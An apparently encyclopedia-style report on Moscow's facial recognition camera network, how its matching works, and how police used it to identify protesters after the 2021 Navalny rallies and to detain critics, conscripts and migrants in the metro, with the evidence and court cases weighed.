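# Facial recognition in Moscow, NtechLab and the identification of protesters

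## Moscow's cameras and how a face is matched to a name

Human rights groups, defence lawyers and former detainees allege that Moscow police use the city's facial recognition cameras to find people who have taken part in protests, and that since 2022 the police have also used them to stop known critics in the metro before a protest begins. The city's first large deployment ran on software from NtechLab, a Russian company founded in 2015 and one of several suppliers.

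Facial recognition software turns the image of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for stored images.

### From 3,000 cameras to a citywide system

Moscow had a large camera network years before it had facial recognition software. From 2012 the city kept recordings for five days, or about 20 million hours of video at any one time. The Department of Information Technologies (DIT) runs the network. Artem Ermolaev, its head at the time, said police officers could not search that much footage without artificial intelligence, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow upgrading CCTV cameras with facial recognition capabilities*.

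Moscow began using facial recognition on part of its camera network in 2017. The city then had 160,000 cameras, but most were not connected to the system because of the cost, according to Security Solutions Today's *Massive Deployment of Face Recognition Systems in Moscow* (2017). Just over 3,000, or about one in fifty, were connected in September 2017, according to a Mayor's Office figure cited in OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022). OVD-Info, an independent Russian group that records detentions and gives legal help, based the study on case files and interviews.

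The 2018 football World Cup was the first big trial. Sergey Chemezov, head of the state corporation Rostec, later said that about 500 cameras had fed video to FindFace Security, an NtechLab product, and that police detained about 180 people in several cities as a result. Some of the cameras were ordinary city cameras, while others were installed in stadiums and the metro for the tournament. Rostec at one time held a minority stake in NtechLab, so Chemezov was not an impartial source.

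In early 2019 Mayor Sergei Sobyanin wrote that facial recognition was already working in the metro and would reach street cameras that year, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow to expand facial biometrics to more of massive surveillance camera network*. The Moscow Times (2019) reported in November that a tender had followed in May for software on up to 200,000 cameras, including 105,000 by the end of the year. The system became fully operational in 2020, according to Bacchi's *Fears raised over facial recognition use at Moscow protests* (2021). In February 2021 the city set aside more than $10 million for high-definition cameras that can recognise faces, including at 85 metro stations, according to The Star's *Moscow to expand metro facial recognition network* (2021).

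Published camera counts for Moscow differ widely, mainly because some cover every camera in the network and others only those connected to recognition software. In early 2019 the network had 167,000 cameras, of which 1,500 were connected, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow’s CCTV network to deploy facial recognition to 70 times more cameras*. Reports often confuse the two counts. The Moscow Times' *Mass Surveillance in Russia Expands Rapidly Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) gives Moscow more than 200,000 facial recognition cameras, roughly the size of the whole network at the time. A year later the news outlet Eurasianet put the network at around 230,000 cameras, with one third, or some 77,000, connected to recognition software.

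Even the narrower counts cannot be compared from year to year. The city claimed 3,000 connected cameras in 2017 and half that in early 2019. In 2021 it said that video analysis algorithms processed streams from 125,000 cameras, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia broad facial recognition use undermines rights* (2021), far more than the 2024 figure of 77,000. The city seems unlikely to have disconnected 50,000 cameras in between, so "video analysis" probably included other tasks, such as reading number plates.

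The newest total, more than 287,000 cameras in August 2026, comes from Anton Frolov, an executive of the surveillance company RVi Group, in an interview with Крачун (2026), *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями*. Frolov said the city runs about 30 algorithms on the streams, including face recognition, but did not say how many cameras use it. *Surveillance of the population*, a chapter by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) that draws on interviews from October 2025, has no new figure for 2025 either and still relies on the Eurasianet numbers. One third is therefore the best available estimate of the share of cameras connected to face recognition, and it is more than two years old.

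### How the software compares two faces

The software first finds faces in a video frame, cuts them out and straightens them so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network then converts each cut-out into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that have no plain meaning individually. Developers train the network on a large collection of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people do not. Yuri Malkov, a developer who explained the process to OVD-Info, mentioned public photographs of famous people as training material. Medical masks temporarily disrupted such systems in 2020. Another developer, Anton Maltsev, said that shops which tracked their customers had retrained systems working within a month or two, with some loss of accuracy.

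Comparing two faces is then arithmetic. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the vector *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per face, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. Software can convert the result into a percentage, and some protest case files include such percentages.

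This similarity score is not the probability that the two images show the same person, although police documents and even some experts describe it as one. The score depends only on the two images, while the probability also depends on how many other faces the software searched and whether the person sought was anywhere near the camera. A score of 78% for the best match among a hundred faces is much stronger evidence than the same score for the best match among ten million, where a few strangers are bound to look alike.

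Someone therefore has to set a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. A high threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people sought, especially when the light is poor or the face is turned away. Ekaterina Abashina, a lawyer with the Russian digital rights organisation Roskomsvoboda, could not point to any rule on how high a score must be before police may open an inquiry or a case based on it.

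In live matching, the software compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist of faces for which police want an alert, and a match above the threshold triggers one within seconds. To search stored footage, an officer uploads a photograph of a known person and receives a ranked list of recordings in which a similar face appears, with places and times. An officer can also compare an unknown face in a recording with passport photographs to get a list of named candidates. These searches are limited to footage that is still stored. DIT says that footage is kept for five days from cameras at building entrances and in courtyards and for thirty days from places where crowds gather, and that a reserved recording is kept for thirty days more.

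Live matching in a city the size of Moscow produces false alerts even when the software is very accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose cameras record faces 1 million times in a day and the software compares each recorded face with a watchlist of 1,000 people, making 1 billion comparisons. If it wrongly matches two different people only once in 10 million comparisons, it raises 100 false alerts that day. If 20 people on the list also pass the cameras and the software identifies all of them, five in six alerts are for the wrong person.

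Searching fewer photographs produces fewer false matches, so police have a reason to narrow a search before they run it. At that error rate, comparing one protester's face with 12 million passport photographs would produce 1.2 false matches on average, and comparing it with 30,000 would produce 0.003. Maltsev described how phone billing records could narrow the pool to the tens of thousands of people who were near a protest. He was explaining what is technically possible, not a case he knew of.

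Two black-market searches give a rough idea of errors in practice. In 2019 the news outlet MBKh Media looked into the sale of access to the city's cameras. The Moscow Times (2019) reported in December that a search for a man named Kaganskikh failed to find him and returned 238 photographs of other people, including women. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova of Roskomsvoboda sent a seller her own photograph and got back a month of her supposed movements from 79 cameras. The data were right in 71 percent of cases, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia expands facial recognition despite privacy concerns* (2020). Each test involved a single face and software that is now years out of date, so neither is a good measure of the error rate today. But Kuznetsova's purchase shows that one photograph was enough to reconstruct much of a person's month.

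### Where the footage is and where the names are

City footage goes to the Unified Data Storage and Processing Center (ECHD, its Russian abbreviation), which DIT operates. The ECHD has a video analysis module called PARSIV. In a 2019 note on their own results, Moscow police wrote that PARSIV 2.0 shortened their work on video archives and let them identify people through cameras at the entrances of residential buildings. The metro has a separate system, Sfera (also spelled Sphere or Sphera), under the city's transport department. It alerts police to people on a watchlist and has led to many detentions of activists.

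The names are in police databases. OVD-Info found several of these mentioned in protest case files, including "Russian Passport", which holds data on passports that are no longer valid; a search engine called Sledopyt-M (Pathfinder-M); and integrated federal and regional databases that hold passport details, home addresses and past prosecutions.

When the city published *Safety and security* on mos.ru, about 16,000 users from the police and from federal and regional security agencies had access to its system. The city says that each agency has its own level of access, that police must ask for specific information, and that the system logs every request. These safeguards did not stop the sale of Kuznetsova's data. Two Moscow police officers pleaded guilty, and the court closed the case by fining them 10,000 and 20,000 rubles, about the price of a single face search on the black market.

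Moscow's courts have relied on the separation between footage and names. In one appeal ruling, the Moscow City Court stated that the ECHD "lacks personal data of citizens", such as full names, and lacks the biometric data needed to establish identity. The court gave iris, height and weight as examples of biometric data but did not mention the face. In another ruling, on 18 May 2021, it reasoned that the algorithm only compares camera images with a photograph from the police, who do not tell DIT the person's name.

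All of this may be true of the ECHD by itself, but police can still identify people by combining it with passport photographs. An officer who has a named person's passport photograph sends the ECHD only the photograph, and the camera address and time it returns show where that person was. Police can also take a still of an unknown marcher from the ECHD and find the name by comparing it with passport photographs. Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for personal data, takes a view that fits this practice better than the court's. It holds that footage is not biometric data while it is in storage, but becomes so once somebody processes it to identify a particular person.

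The roles of DIT and the police may also be less clearly divided than the court described. An officer of the police Center for Combating Extremism testified that DIT had sent the center both footage of a protest on 21 April 2021 and a list of potential protesters. OVD-Info could not find out whether DIT or the police had initiated this.

### Face Pay and the growing stock of face images

Since October 2021 metro passengers have been able to voluntarily give the city a photograph through Face Pay, which links it to a bank card and a metro card so that they can pay at the gate by looking into a camera. The service spread to Kazan, St Petersburg and several other cities between August 2024 and March 2025, according to EUAA. Москва 24's *Собянин* (2026) reported in June that Sobyanin had promised payment by face on all the Moscow Central Diameters, the suburban lines that cross the city, by the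 end of 2026.

The federal government is also expanding its use of biometrics. In September President Vladimir Putin told officials to consider using the state's Unified Biometric System for public transport fares, according to РИА Новости's *Путин поручил рассмотреть использование биометрии для оплаты в транспорте* (2026). By October the system held records of 55 million people, who had used it for 450 million transactions, including scooter rentals and proof of age for energy drinks, a ministry official said in Российская газета's *Минцифры* (2026). Two airports already use facial recognition to board passengers, and Russian Railways plans to expand the method on long-distance trains in 2027, according to RT's *Российские железные дороги расширят посадку пассажиров по биометрии в 2027 году* (2026).

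A recent frontal photograph with a name attached works better for recognition than a fifteen-year-old passport picture. Egor Burkov, another developer who spoke to OVD-Info, was certain that the state uses every new photograph it asks for to improve its database, but this was his inference. The protest files that OVD-Info studied contained photographs from passports, social cards and social networks. Most of the files are older than Face Pay, so they cannot show whether police now also use payment or boarding photographs.

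### The authorities' case for the system

Officials defend the system as a way to catch wanted criminals, find missing people and, during the pandemic, enforce quarantine. Their early figures were modest. The Moscow Times (2019) reported in June 2019 that police and city officials had counted 90 people caught through 1,000 courtyard cameras since August 2017, 152 detentions at public events since March 2018, and up to 10 criminals caught a month in the metro.

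Recent figures are much larger. On 26 November 2026 Sobyanin said that police had used recognition to detain more than 18,600 people on the federal wanted list since 2021 and to find more than 2,300 missing people, according to *Собянин представил Путину ИИ-сервисы, помогающие управлять мегаполисом* by Агентство «Москва», a news agency that the city helps to fund. Putin said the same day that the system had helped to reduce crime, according to Москва 24's *Путин отметил, что система распознавания лиц в Москве помогла снизить преступность* (2026). In August, while he headed the ruling party's list for the parliamentary election, Sobyanin had given a higher figure of more than 30,000 wanted people detained in one year. Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц* makes clear that this figure covers all 60 regions that now use Sfera, not just Moscow.

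Outsiders can do little to check these numbers, which come without a breakdown by offence, a count of false alerts, or an estimate of how many of the same people police would have found anyway. Caution is also warranted because in early 2019 the authorities credited the recognition system with helping to investigate 70 percent of Moscow's crimes, when about one camera in a hundred recognised faces. Sobyanin himself, however, attributed the 70 percent to camera recordings in general.

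The quarantine cases are better documented. According to press reports, about 200 people had been caught breaking isolation rules by mid-March 2020, and OVD-Info found mentions of PARSIV in court rulings from that year on breaches of the epidemic rules.

The official targets have always included people other than criminals and the missing. According to the Moscow City Court, police use the ECHD's video analysis to look for people on the federal wanted list, people under administrative supervision, and people whom a court has barred from mass events. Someone who merely walked in an unauthorised march belongs to none of these groups. When Bacchi asked about the protests of early 2021, DIT replied that it operated in strict accordance with Russian law and referred questions about the cameras' use to law enforcement, but Moscow's police did not answer.

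## How people were identified after the pro-Navalny protests of 2021

Police arrested the opposition politician Alexei Navalny on 17 January 2021, when he returned to Moscow from Germany after treatment for poisoning. His supporters protested across the country on 23 and 31 January. On 2 February a court sent him to prison, and on 31 March he began a hunger strike to demand medical care. His supporters protested again on 21 April. The authorities had not approved any of these rallies, so participants could be charged under Article 20.2 of the Code of Administrative Offences, which covers breaches of the rules for public events.

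### Few arrests on the day, then home visits

In January Moscow police arrested more people than they could process. Meduza's *Hard knocks* describes buses full of detainees waiting for hours in the cold, and cells for eight people that held as many as 28. On 21 April Moscow police mostly stood back, making about 60 arrests by Meduza's estimate and 48 by OVD-Info's count. Police elsewhere showed less restraint. OVD-Info's *Suppression of the April 21 protests* (2021) counts almost 2,000 detentions nationwide that day, at least 839 of them in St Petersburg, where officers used batons and stun guns.

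Sources close to the government told Meduza that the Kremlin had recommended police restraint in Moscow, so that arrests would not draw attention from President Putin's state-of-the-nation speech, given hours earlier. Another source, close to the anti-extremism police, said that officers had arrested a few instigators and that the most active of the others "will be identified on cameras and issued a fine". All of these sources were anonymous, but police later did roughly what the last one described.

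Over the following week OVD-Info recorded 115 detentions across Russia, 58 of them in Moscow, according to Meduza's *Russian police arrest more than 100 people* (2021). Officers there typically waited near people's homes and detained them as they left or came back. They caught Alexander Agadzhanyan, a university professor, on his way home from work and kept him overnight despite his asthma. A court fined him 20,000 rubles the next day. In May a man rang a climbing instructor and said he wanted lessons for his child. When she came to meet him, people in plain clothes took her to a police station.

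Leonid Gozman, an opposition politician, thought this frightened more people than mass arrests had. In RFE/RL's *Russia Unveils A New Tactic To Deter Dissent*, he said that police used to detain 2 or 3 percent of a crowd and everybody else went home relieved, but now anyone who had marched could expect a knock on the door up to a year later. Police have twelve months to bring a charge under Article 20.2, compared with three for most administrative offences. In September they detained Oleg Yurasov, a Muscovite, over the 23 January rally and held him for 48 hours before a court fined him 150,000 rubles. The city says it deletes footage after sixty days at most, so in late cases like this one police must have saved the recording months earlier or used video from somewhere else.

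### From footage to verdict

According to OVD-Info's reconstruction, a police unit, often the Center for Combating Extremism, usually asks the city's IT department, DIT, for recordings from cameras near the protest, though some rulings state only that the unit "received" the video. Officers then make a table with a still from the video and a photograph of the suspect from a passport or a social card, which Moscow issues to residents who receive benefits. Some stills are labeled with the name of the camera, fewer with the name of an algorithm, and very few with a similarity score. In other files, an officer has circled one person in the crowd with a pen.

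The file on Dmitry Ivanov, an activist who wrote the Telegram channel "Protest MSU", is unusually explicit about how police identified him. On 2 March 2021 police wrote a report accusing him of obstructing traffic at the rally of 23 January, an offence under part 6.1 of Article 20.2. They put the similarity between his face in the video and his photograph at 77.87%, although he was wearing a medical mask. According to the file, they had established his presence with PARSIV, the city's video analysis module. The file also contained video from the entrance of the building where he lived. A caption in OVD-Info's study links the masked pictures to 21 April, but the police report predates that day and can only concern the winter protests. Ivanov later went to prison in a separate criminal case, according to Memorial's *Ivanov Dmitry Aleksandrovich*.

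Police also gave a score in their report on Elena Shuvalova, a deputy in the Moscow City Duma. They compared a still from the winter protests with a photograph from an expired passport, and also added a picture from the camera at the entrance to her building. Such cameras helped police find people as well as identify them. At one Moscow station, an officer showed a detainee an entrance camera picture on WhatsApp and told him, "We know where you live."

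The arrest usually came without warning. On Sunday 25 April, four days after the protest, officers knocked at the dormitory room of Artem Pugachev, a student, and took him to a station without explaining why. There he could read the report of the officer who had supposedly found him on video, but he did not see the video until his hearing, after two days in custody. A court assistant played a disc of footage from an ordinary city camera. It showed a stream of people walking down a street and froze when Pugachev turned his face to the camera.

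The court sentenced Pugachev to ten days' arrest. Police had already brought one case against him over an event on 2 February, so they could charge him with a repeat violation under part 8 of the article. Most people in OVD-Info's study faced charges under part 5, which covers ordinary participants and does not allow arrest. Pugachev told OVD-Info that he would stay away from protests for the time being, because further rulings could expose him to a criminal charge.

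Judges often accepted an officer's word that the person in the video was the defendant, without calling the officer to explain how he knew. A few did not, including a judge at the Perovsky District Court who sent a case back because nothing in the file showed how police had identified the woman in the picture. The judge could see only passers-by on a pavement. Among Moscow cases with signs of facial recognition, OVD-Info found ten that courts returned to the police between January and 20 July 2021 and six that they closed. One judge in Zelenograd closed all six on a single day, so these rulings hardly amount to a trend. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* counts 153 appeals against guilty verdicts in Moscow, of which about 90% failed.

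### How many people, and where

The published figures cover different places and count different things.

| What was counted | Where | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 detentions after the protest | Moscow | Week after 21 April 2021, early count | Meduza |
| More than 100 detentions after the protest | Moscow | Same week, later count | OVD-Info |
| More than 180 court cases under Article 20.2 | Moscow | Same week | OVD-Info |
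| 363 detentions over the protests of 21 April | All Russia | 2021 | OVD-Info |
| 454 detentions over all protests, including the 363 | All Russia | 2021 | OVD-Info |
| More than 2,000 court cases reviewed | Moscow | Mostly 2018 to 2022 | Reuters |

OVD-Info counts at least 454 "post factum" detentions, in which police detained people for a protest that was already over. Of these, 363 were tied to 21 April and 91 to the January rallies and two September protests on Moscow's Pushkin Square. The total includes people whom police accused of organising a rally because of their online posts, and police did not need a camera to find them.

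OVD-Info looked more closely at 164 people who had contacted it after 21 April. Its map places 136 of them in Moscow and the other 28 in 17 cities. Of the 164, 125 saw the images that police used against them and 99 faced charges under Article 20.2. Police released 33 without a report, for instance because the station could not play the video or officers could not match the person to the picture. This sample cannot be used to estimate what share of detained protesters police found through cameras, because all 164 had learned from police or in court that there was photo or video evidence against them.

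Most marchers heard nothing from the authorities. The official count for Moscow on 21 April was about 6,000 people. The 180 court cases of the following week equal about 3 percent of that crowd, or less if the count was too low, as official counts of protests often are. That is close to the share that Gozman said police used to detain on the spot.

Reuters's review is better evidence for Moscow because it started from court records rather than from people who had asked a rights group for help. In *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Masri reported that cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. In most cases that relied on surveillance, police had used footage from DIT. Some rulings describe a comparison with passport photographs, but only "several" directly mention a facial recognition algorithm, so recognition software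 may have played no part in some of the arrests.

The practice continued after April. Four days after a Communist Party protest on 20 September, Moscow police announced that they had detained more than 30 people over it and were still identifying participants. According to the EUAA, in March 2024 police detained several people who had attended Navalny's funeral, reportedly after identifying them from camera footage or online videos.

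### What shows that police used recognition software

Video in a case file does not prove that software found the person. Police filmed protests long before 2021 and sometimes detained participants days or weeks later, but these were usually activists, journalists or public figures whom officers knew by sight. Of the 2021 rulings under Article 20.2 that OVD-Info could examine, only six mention recognition in some form. In four, the mention came from the defence. Another lists "tools of personal identification through a photo" among the police evidence, and the last refers to "biometric facial identification".

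OVD-Info suspects that police leave facial recognition out of the case files because its legality is doubtful, though no official has confirmed this. Russian law lets police process biometric data without consent during investigative activities, but the Constitutional Court has held that such activities must concern a crime, and Article 20.2 is not a criminal article.

Printed match scores are the best evidence that police used facial recognition. Software must have compared the images of Ivanov, because an officer comparing two pictures by eye would not arrive at a score of 77.87%. However, the score does not show how police got his name. The software may have picked him out of a large database, or an officer who already recognised him may have run the comparison to have something to put in the file. The second explanation is quite possible for both Ivanov, a known activist, and Shuvalova,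 an elected politician.

PARSIV appears in seven more protest rulings. A mention of it is also good evidence of facial recognition, but slightly weaker than a score, because police also use the module for other work with recordings. Neither a score nor a mention of PARSIV shows which company supplied the software. The city runs algorithms from four companies side by side, according to ICT.Moscow's *Smart projects*.

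Officers were much more open about facial recognition in conversation than in written records. In January, officers who detained Mikhail Schulmann, the husband of a well-known political scientist, said that "face control" on the metro cameras had picked him out, his lawyer told Bacchi. After the September protest, police stopped Sergei Obukhov, a Communist member of the national parliament, in the metro and showed him a phone with a video still next to an old photograph of him. Officers in such cases may have been repeating what a colleague told them, or exaggerating to frighten someone.

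In one case, police documented their use of facial recognition. On 2 February they detained Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, at Krylatskoye metro station over the rally of 23 January. They wrote in their report that the "Face Control facial recognition system" on a ticket gate had identified him as a person under monitoring. This is direct evidence that police used facial recognition to find a man they were already looking for, but it does not show how they had learned that he was at the rally.

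Many of the people detained were not public figures, which is harder to explain without facial recognition software. Only 37 of OVD-Info's 164 had been detained at a protest before, so officers are unlikely to have known most of the rest by sight. The number of detentions is weaker evidence that police used the software. In Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, OVD-Info counted 121 after-the-event detentions in the second half of 2020. Alexey Shlyapuzhnikov, a security expert at Transparency International, told OVD-Info in May 2021 that the recognition system worked at full capacity only in Moscow, so Khabarovsk's police probably traced many of those people by other means.

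Police can also start from a list of names. Before the April protest, a leak exposed the email addresses of people who had registered on the Navalny team's website, and police in St Petersburg detained at least one registrant in advance. An officer with such a list would still have to search hours of footage for each face, and recognition software shortens that search.

The lack of records was also a problem for the European Court of Human Rights in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin carried a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist through the Moscow metro. Police found pictures of him on Telegram that gave no clue to his name, and identified him in less than two days. The Russian government did not comment when the court asked specifically about facial recognition, but it cited a decree on metro cameras that can identify people, which the judges read as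 an implicit admission. The court accepted that police had used facial recognition because nobody offered another explanation for the speed and Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology.

The judges confined this finding to the circumstances of the case. They also noted public information about many similar cases, and OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) explains that they relied particularly on OVD-Info's 2022 study. The judgment therefore does not independently confirm that study, and neither do the statements of the large human rights organisations. Amnesty International's *Russia* responded to news of the April detentions, and Human Rights Watch cited media reports that police had detained or prosecuted more than a dozen people, some of them passers-by, on the basis of recognition data after the January protests.

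*The stalker state* claims more than the evidence supports. It counts at least 595 cases in which the authorities used facial recognition against dissenters, 141 of them preventive. The remaining 454 equal the number of after-the-event detentions that OVD-Info had counted for 2021. The total therefore seems to count all of those detentions as facial recognition cases, including those that began with a social media post.

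Moscow police very likely used recognition software against protesters in 2021, and almost certainly did in the cases with a printed score. For most individuals, its use against them remains an inference. In Pugachev's case, for example, OVD-Info reports neither a score nor a mention of PARSIV, and police had already dealt with him in February.

### Reporters and mistaken matches

Facial recognition software can show that a person was at a protest, but not what they were doing there. On 27 April police visited reporters from at least five news organisations who had covered the Moscow rally. The officer who visited Meduza correspondent Kristina Safonova said he did not know why he had been sent. Police took Alexander Rogoza of the tabloid *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in for questioning and were surprised to learn that he was a journalist, according to a colleague. They noted his editorial assignment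 and let him go. Asked about the visits, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said police were responding to an "outrageous act". Meduza took this to mean the case of a Navalny coordinator in St Petersburg who had reportedly carried press credentials.

Police showed Alexey Korostelev of the television channel Dozhd a video in which he was supposedly chanting with the protesters. He said the man in it was somebody else. His editors confirmed that he had been at the rally, but on assignment and in a vest that marked him as press.

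Other people denied having been at the protest. Police took one man off a train on suspicion of taking part on 21 April. They had four videos but could not say with confidence that he was in any of them, so they released him after he and his lawyer wrote a statement. Another detainee's lawyer had to bring two witnesses to confirm that his client had been elsewhere. In Moscow a judge dismissed the charge against Aleksei Golovenko, a gastroenterologist, after watching a 15-second clip of him walking down a street. Golovenko did not dispute that he had been there but denied that he had come to protest. He had also given the BBC an interview there, so police may not have needed software to find him.

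None of these accounts shows whether the software or an officer made the mistake. The clearest reports of false matches by the system concern cases unrelated to the protests. Human Rights Watch reported that in October 2020 police in the metro detained, searched and fingerprinted Sergey Mezhuyev because the system had matched him to a wanted man. Mezhuyev said the picture of the suspect was a rough composite sketch. The officers acknowledged the error but warned him that his troubles would not be over until they found the wanted man.

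## Detention in the metro to prevent protest, and what the courts said

Georgy Malets, a 30-year-old photo blogger, was on his way to an anti-Kremlin rally in January 2021 when police stopped him in the Moscow metro. They told him that a "Face-ID" camera system had identified him and that he had to come to a police station for checks, according to Reuters' *Face control*. He never reached the rally, whereas most of the people police traced that year had already marched. If the officers told him the truth, he was on a watchlist before the rally began.

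### Detentions on public holidays

Such stops became common after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions that year, in which police held critics of the government to keep them from protesting. Police made 37 of these on 9 May (Victory Day), 43 on 12 June (Russia Day) and 41 on 22 August (Flag Day), according to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*. These three public holidays account for 86 percent of the total. Nine more detentions came on 22 September, the day after President Putin announced a partial mobilisation.

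Reuters refers to 141 people, while OVD-Info refers to 141 cases, and "cases" is probably more accurate. Police stopped Alexander Zharov, a civil rights activist, on all three holidays, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023). If OVD-Info recorded each of his detentions, the 141 cases involve fewer than 141 people. The total number of detentions is probably higher than 141, because OVD-Info can count only those it hears about.

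The figure of 141 is much better supported than the total of 595 cases that OVD-Info reported in August 2023, which seems to be the 141 plus all 454 after-the-event detentions of 2021. If so, the total leaves out any after-the-event detentions in 2022 and all cases from 2023.

Masri, reporting for Reuters, interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in Moscow metro stations. All but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera, the metro's alert system. Police held them for 10 minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them. Seven said officers had told them the aim was to stop them protesting. At least 12 signed a paper before their release, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. Some were not planning to protest that day, including a man going to the theatre with his wife and children and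 a woman taking her mother to the doctor.

Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, was heading to an anti-war protest in May 2022 when police stopped him at a metro station. A little over a week earlier, he had stood alone on Pushkin Square with a home-made poster against the war. Officers told him the metro's system had flagged him because of his political activism. They released him after a few hours and detained him again that day on his way home. A man from the Center for Combating Extremism then advised him to avoid demonstrations because he had a young child to care for, which Chernyshov took as a threat. Police detained him in the metro again in June, August and September. The last time, he said, they kept him handcuffed in a cell overnight and used a stun gun on him when he asked them to loosen the cuffs. He has since moved to the United States.

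Police repeatedly found Luba Krutenko, an architect with two earlier protest arrests, in the metro and elsewhere. They came to her home seven or eight times in March and April 2022, and an officer told her by phone that they could check the camera at her building's entrance to see whether she was in. On 6 May they were waiting on the platform beside her carriage when she returned from a holiday, though they may have learned the carriage number from her ticket rather than from a camera. On 9 May two officers stopped her just inside a metro station and said that the camera at the gate had recognised her. At the police station an officer said they had a list of people likely to join a protest that day and were trying to keep them away. They released her after about three hours, and she left Russia in September.

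These accounts come from the detainees, and the Russian authorities did not answer Reuters' questions about them. But some detainees had supporting material. Zharov had filmed his detention, and Krutenko had a video of the officers on the platform and a copy of a warning she had signed.

### How an alert works

Court papers published by OVD-Info confirm the detainees' accounts in important respects and show how quickly police can act. In one case, a man was on Sfera's watchlist from 16:59 on 21 September 2022, the day Putin announced the mobilisation. At about 19:44 on 30 September, Sfera's operator alerted a police officer that someone "resembling" him was passing through the north entrance hall of a metro station. At 19:46 police detained him on the platform of Krasnye Vorota station and took him to the police room. The times come from the officer's statement, which the Nikulinsky District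 Court cited in its ruling of 1 March 2023.

An operator therefore passes the software's matches to the officer, but the ruling does not specify what the operator checks first. It also gives no similarity score and no reason for the listing. The dates suggest a political reason, since Putin signed the documents annexing four Ukrainian regions on the day of the detention.

Another ruling by the same court does give a reason. Two police officers testified that at about 13:00 on 22 August 2022 a Sfera operator texted them that a woman on the system's wanted list "for participation in a rally" had entered Novoperedelkino station. They had her leave her train and took her to the police room, where they checked her name in a police database.

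The metro cases provide stronger evidence of facial recognition than the files on most of the 2021 prosecutions. Police rarely recorded its use in those files, but in the metro cases officers named the system and described the alert to a court. They may have done so because they had to justify stopping somebody who had done nothing that day, and the alert was their only justification.

Sfera may also keep a record of where listed people have been. Sergei Pinchuk, a courier who had protested alone in front of the Kremlin, told Masri that police showed up seconds after he entered the metro on 9 May. Their handheld device contained about ten photographs of him, all of which seemed to be from metro cameras on different dates.

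### Who is on the list

Most of Masri's interviewees had joined earlier protests, and all were critical of the Kremlin. According to OVD-Info, police admitted in some cases that they had listed people because of earlier prosecutions under Article 20.2, which covers public events. They also used convictions for "discrediting" the armed forces, another administrative offence. Police in Moscow's Tverskoy district wrote to one detainee that Sfera had identified them as a participant in a rally and that a database had confirmed two earlier cases under Article 20.2. Officers had "therefore" given the detainee a verbal reprimand and a warning. The detainee had already faced proceedings in both cases, and the police mentioned no new offence in the letter.

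Officers often told detainees that they were on a "wanted list", but this was almost certainly not the list of criminal suspects and fugitives, because police would not normally release a fugitive after 40 minutes with a warning.

It remains unknown who adds names to Sfera's list, what grounds they need, how long a name stays there and how a person can get off it. The metro system belongs to the city's transport department, but police officers stop and question people. The Center for Combating Extremism's role in Chernyshov's case suggests, but does not prove, that it supplies some names. The officers who stop people may not know why they were flagged. Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist with the independent outlet SOTA, told IPI, a press freedom group, that police stopped him on a 12 June holiday as soon as he entered the metro. He had no criminal record or unpaid fines and had not been at any recent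 protest, and the officers did not know why the system had flagged him.

### Conscripts and migrants

The authorities have used the same method on people with no history of protest. OVD-Info reported in 2023 that facial recognition had become part of the wartime draft. That spring Kyrgyzstan, where many Russians had gone to avoid being called up, joined the Russian system, so cameras there can help trace people on Russia's wanted list.

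In October 2025 police in the metro detained a 19-year-old who was contesting his draft order and took him to a conscription center on Ugreshskaya Street, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). About 20 other young men were reportedly there in similar circumstances. Oleg Filatchev, head of the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia, said that enlistment offices flag men who challenge their draft in court as if they were draft dodgers, after which the cameras can trigger their detention. The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders* quotes the same group as saying that it had used a legal remedy, appealing the young man's order out of court, and was only preparing to go further. Both articles rely on one organisation, and Filatchev's explanation has no official confirmation.

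The most recent evidence concerns migrants. At the end of August 2026, the Interior Ministry announced that police had detained about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro for breaking migration law, according to Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*. The ministry credited a "newest technology" that covers airports, railway stations, river ports and city transport. It did not explain the technology, but its footage shows officers checking face matches in an app (RFE/RL, 2026). The ministry called the operation a successful experiment and promised regular raids, including in other regions. It did not mention Sfera, so this may be a newer federal system that uses the metro's cameras.

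It is harder to tell whether police still detain critics on public holidays, because OVD-Info's count of 141 covers only 2022. Protest has become rare, so police have less need for preventive detentions. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) reports that police made about a third as many arrests at protests in 2025 as in 2024, and fewer than in any other year of the war, but warns against reading this as a softening of repression. Police still have the means to detain people preventively, and the raids on migrants suggest that they now have those means well beyond Moscow.

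### Challenges in Russian courts

Russians went to court over the cameras before the metro detentions became common. In November 2019, Moscow's Savyolovsky District Court refused to examine civil rights activist Alyona Popova's claim that the city's video surveillance violated her privacy, according to Amnesty International. Popova and the politician Vladimir Milov then sued over the use of facial recognition at a September 2019 rally. They asked the Tverskoy District Court to ban the technology at rallies and order the stored data deleted. They lost, and lawyers from the rights group Agora took the complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, according to OVD-Info.

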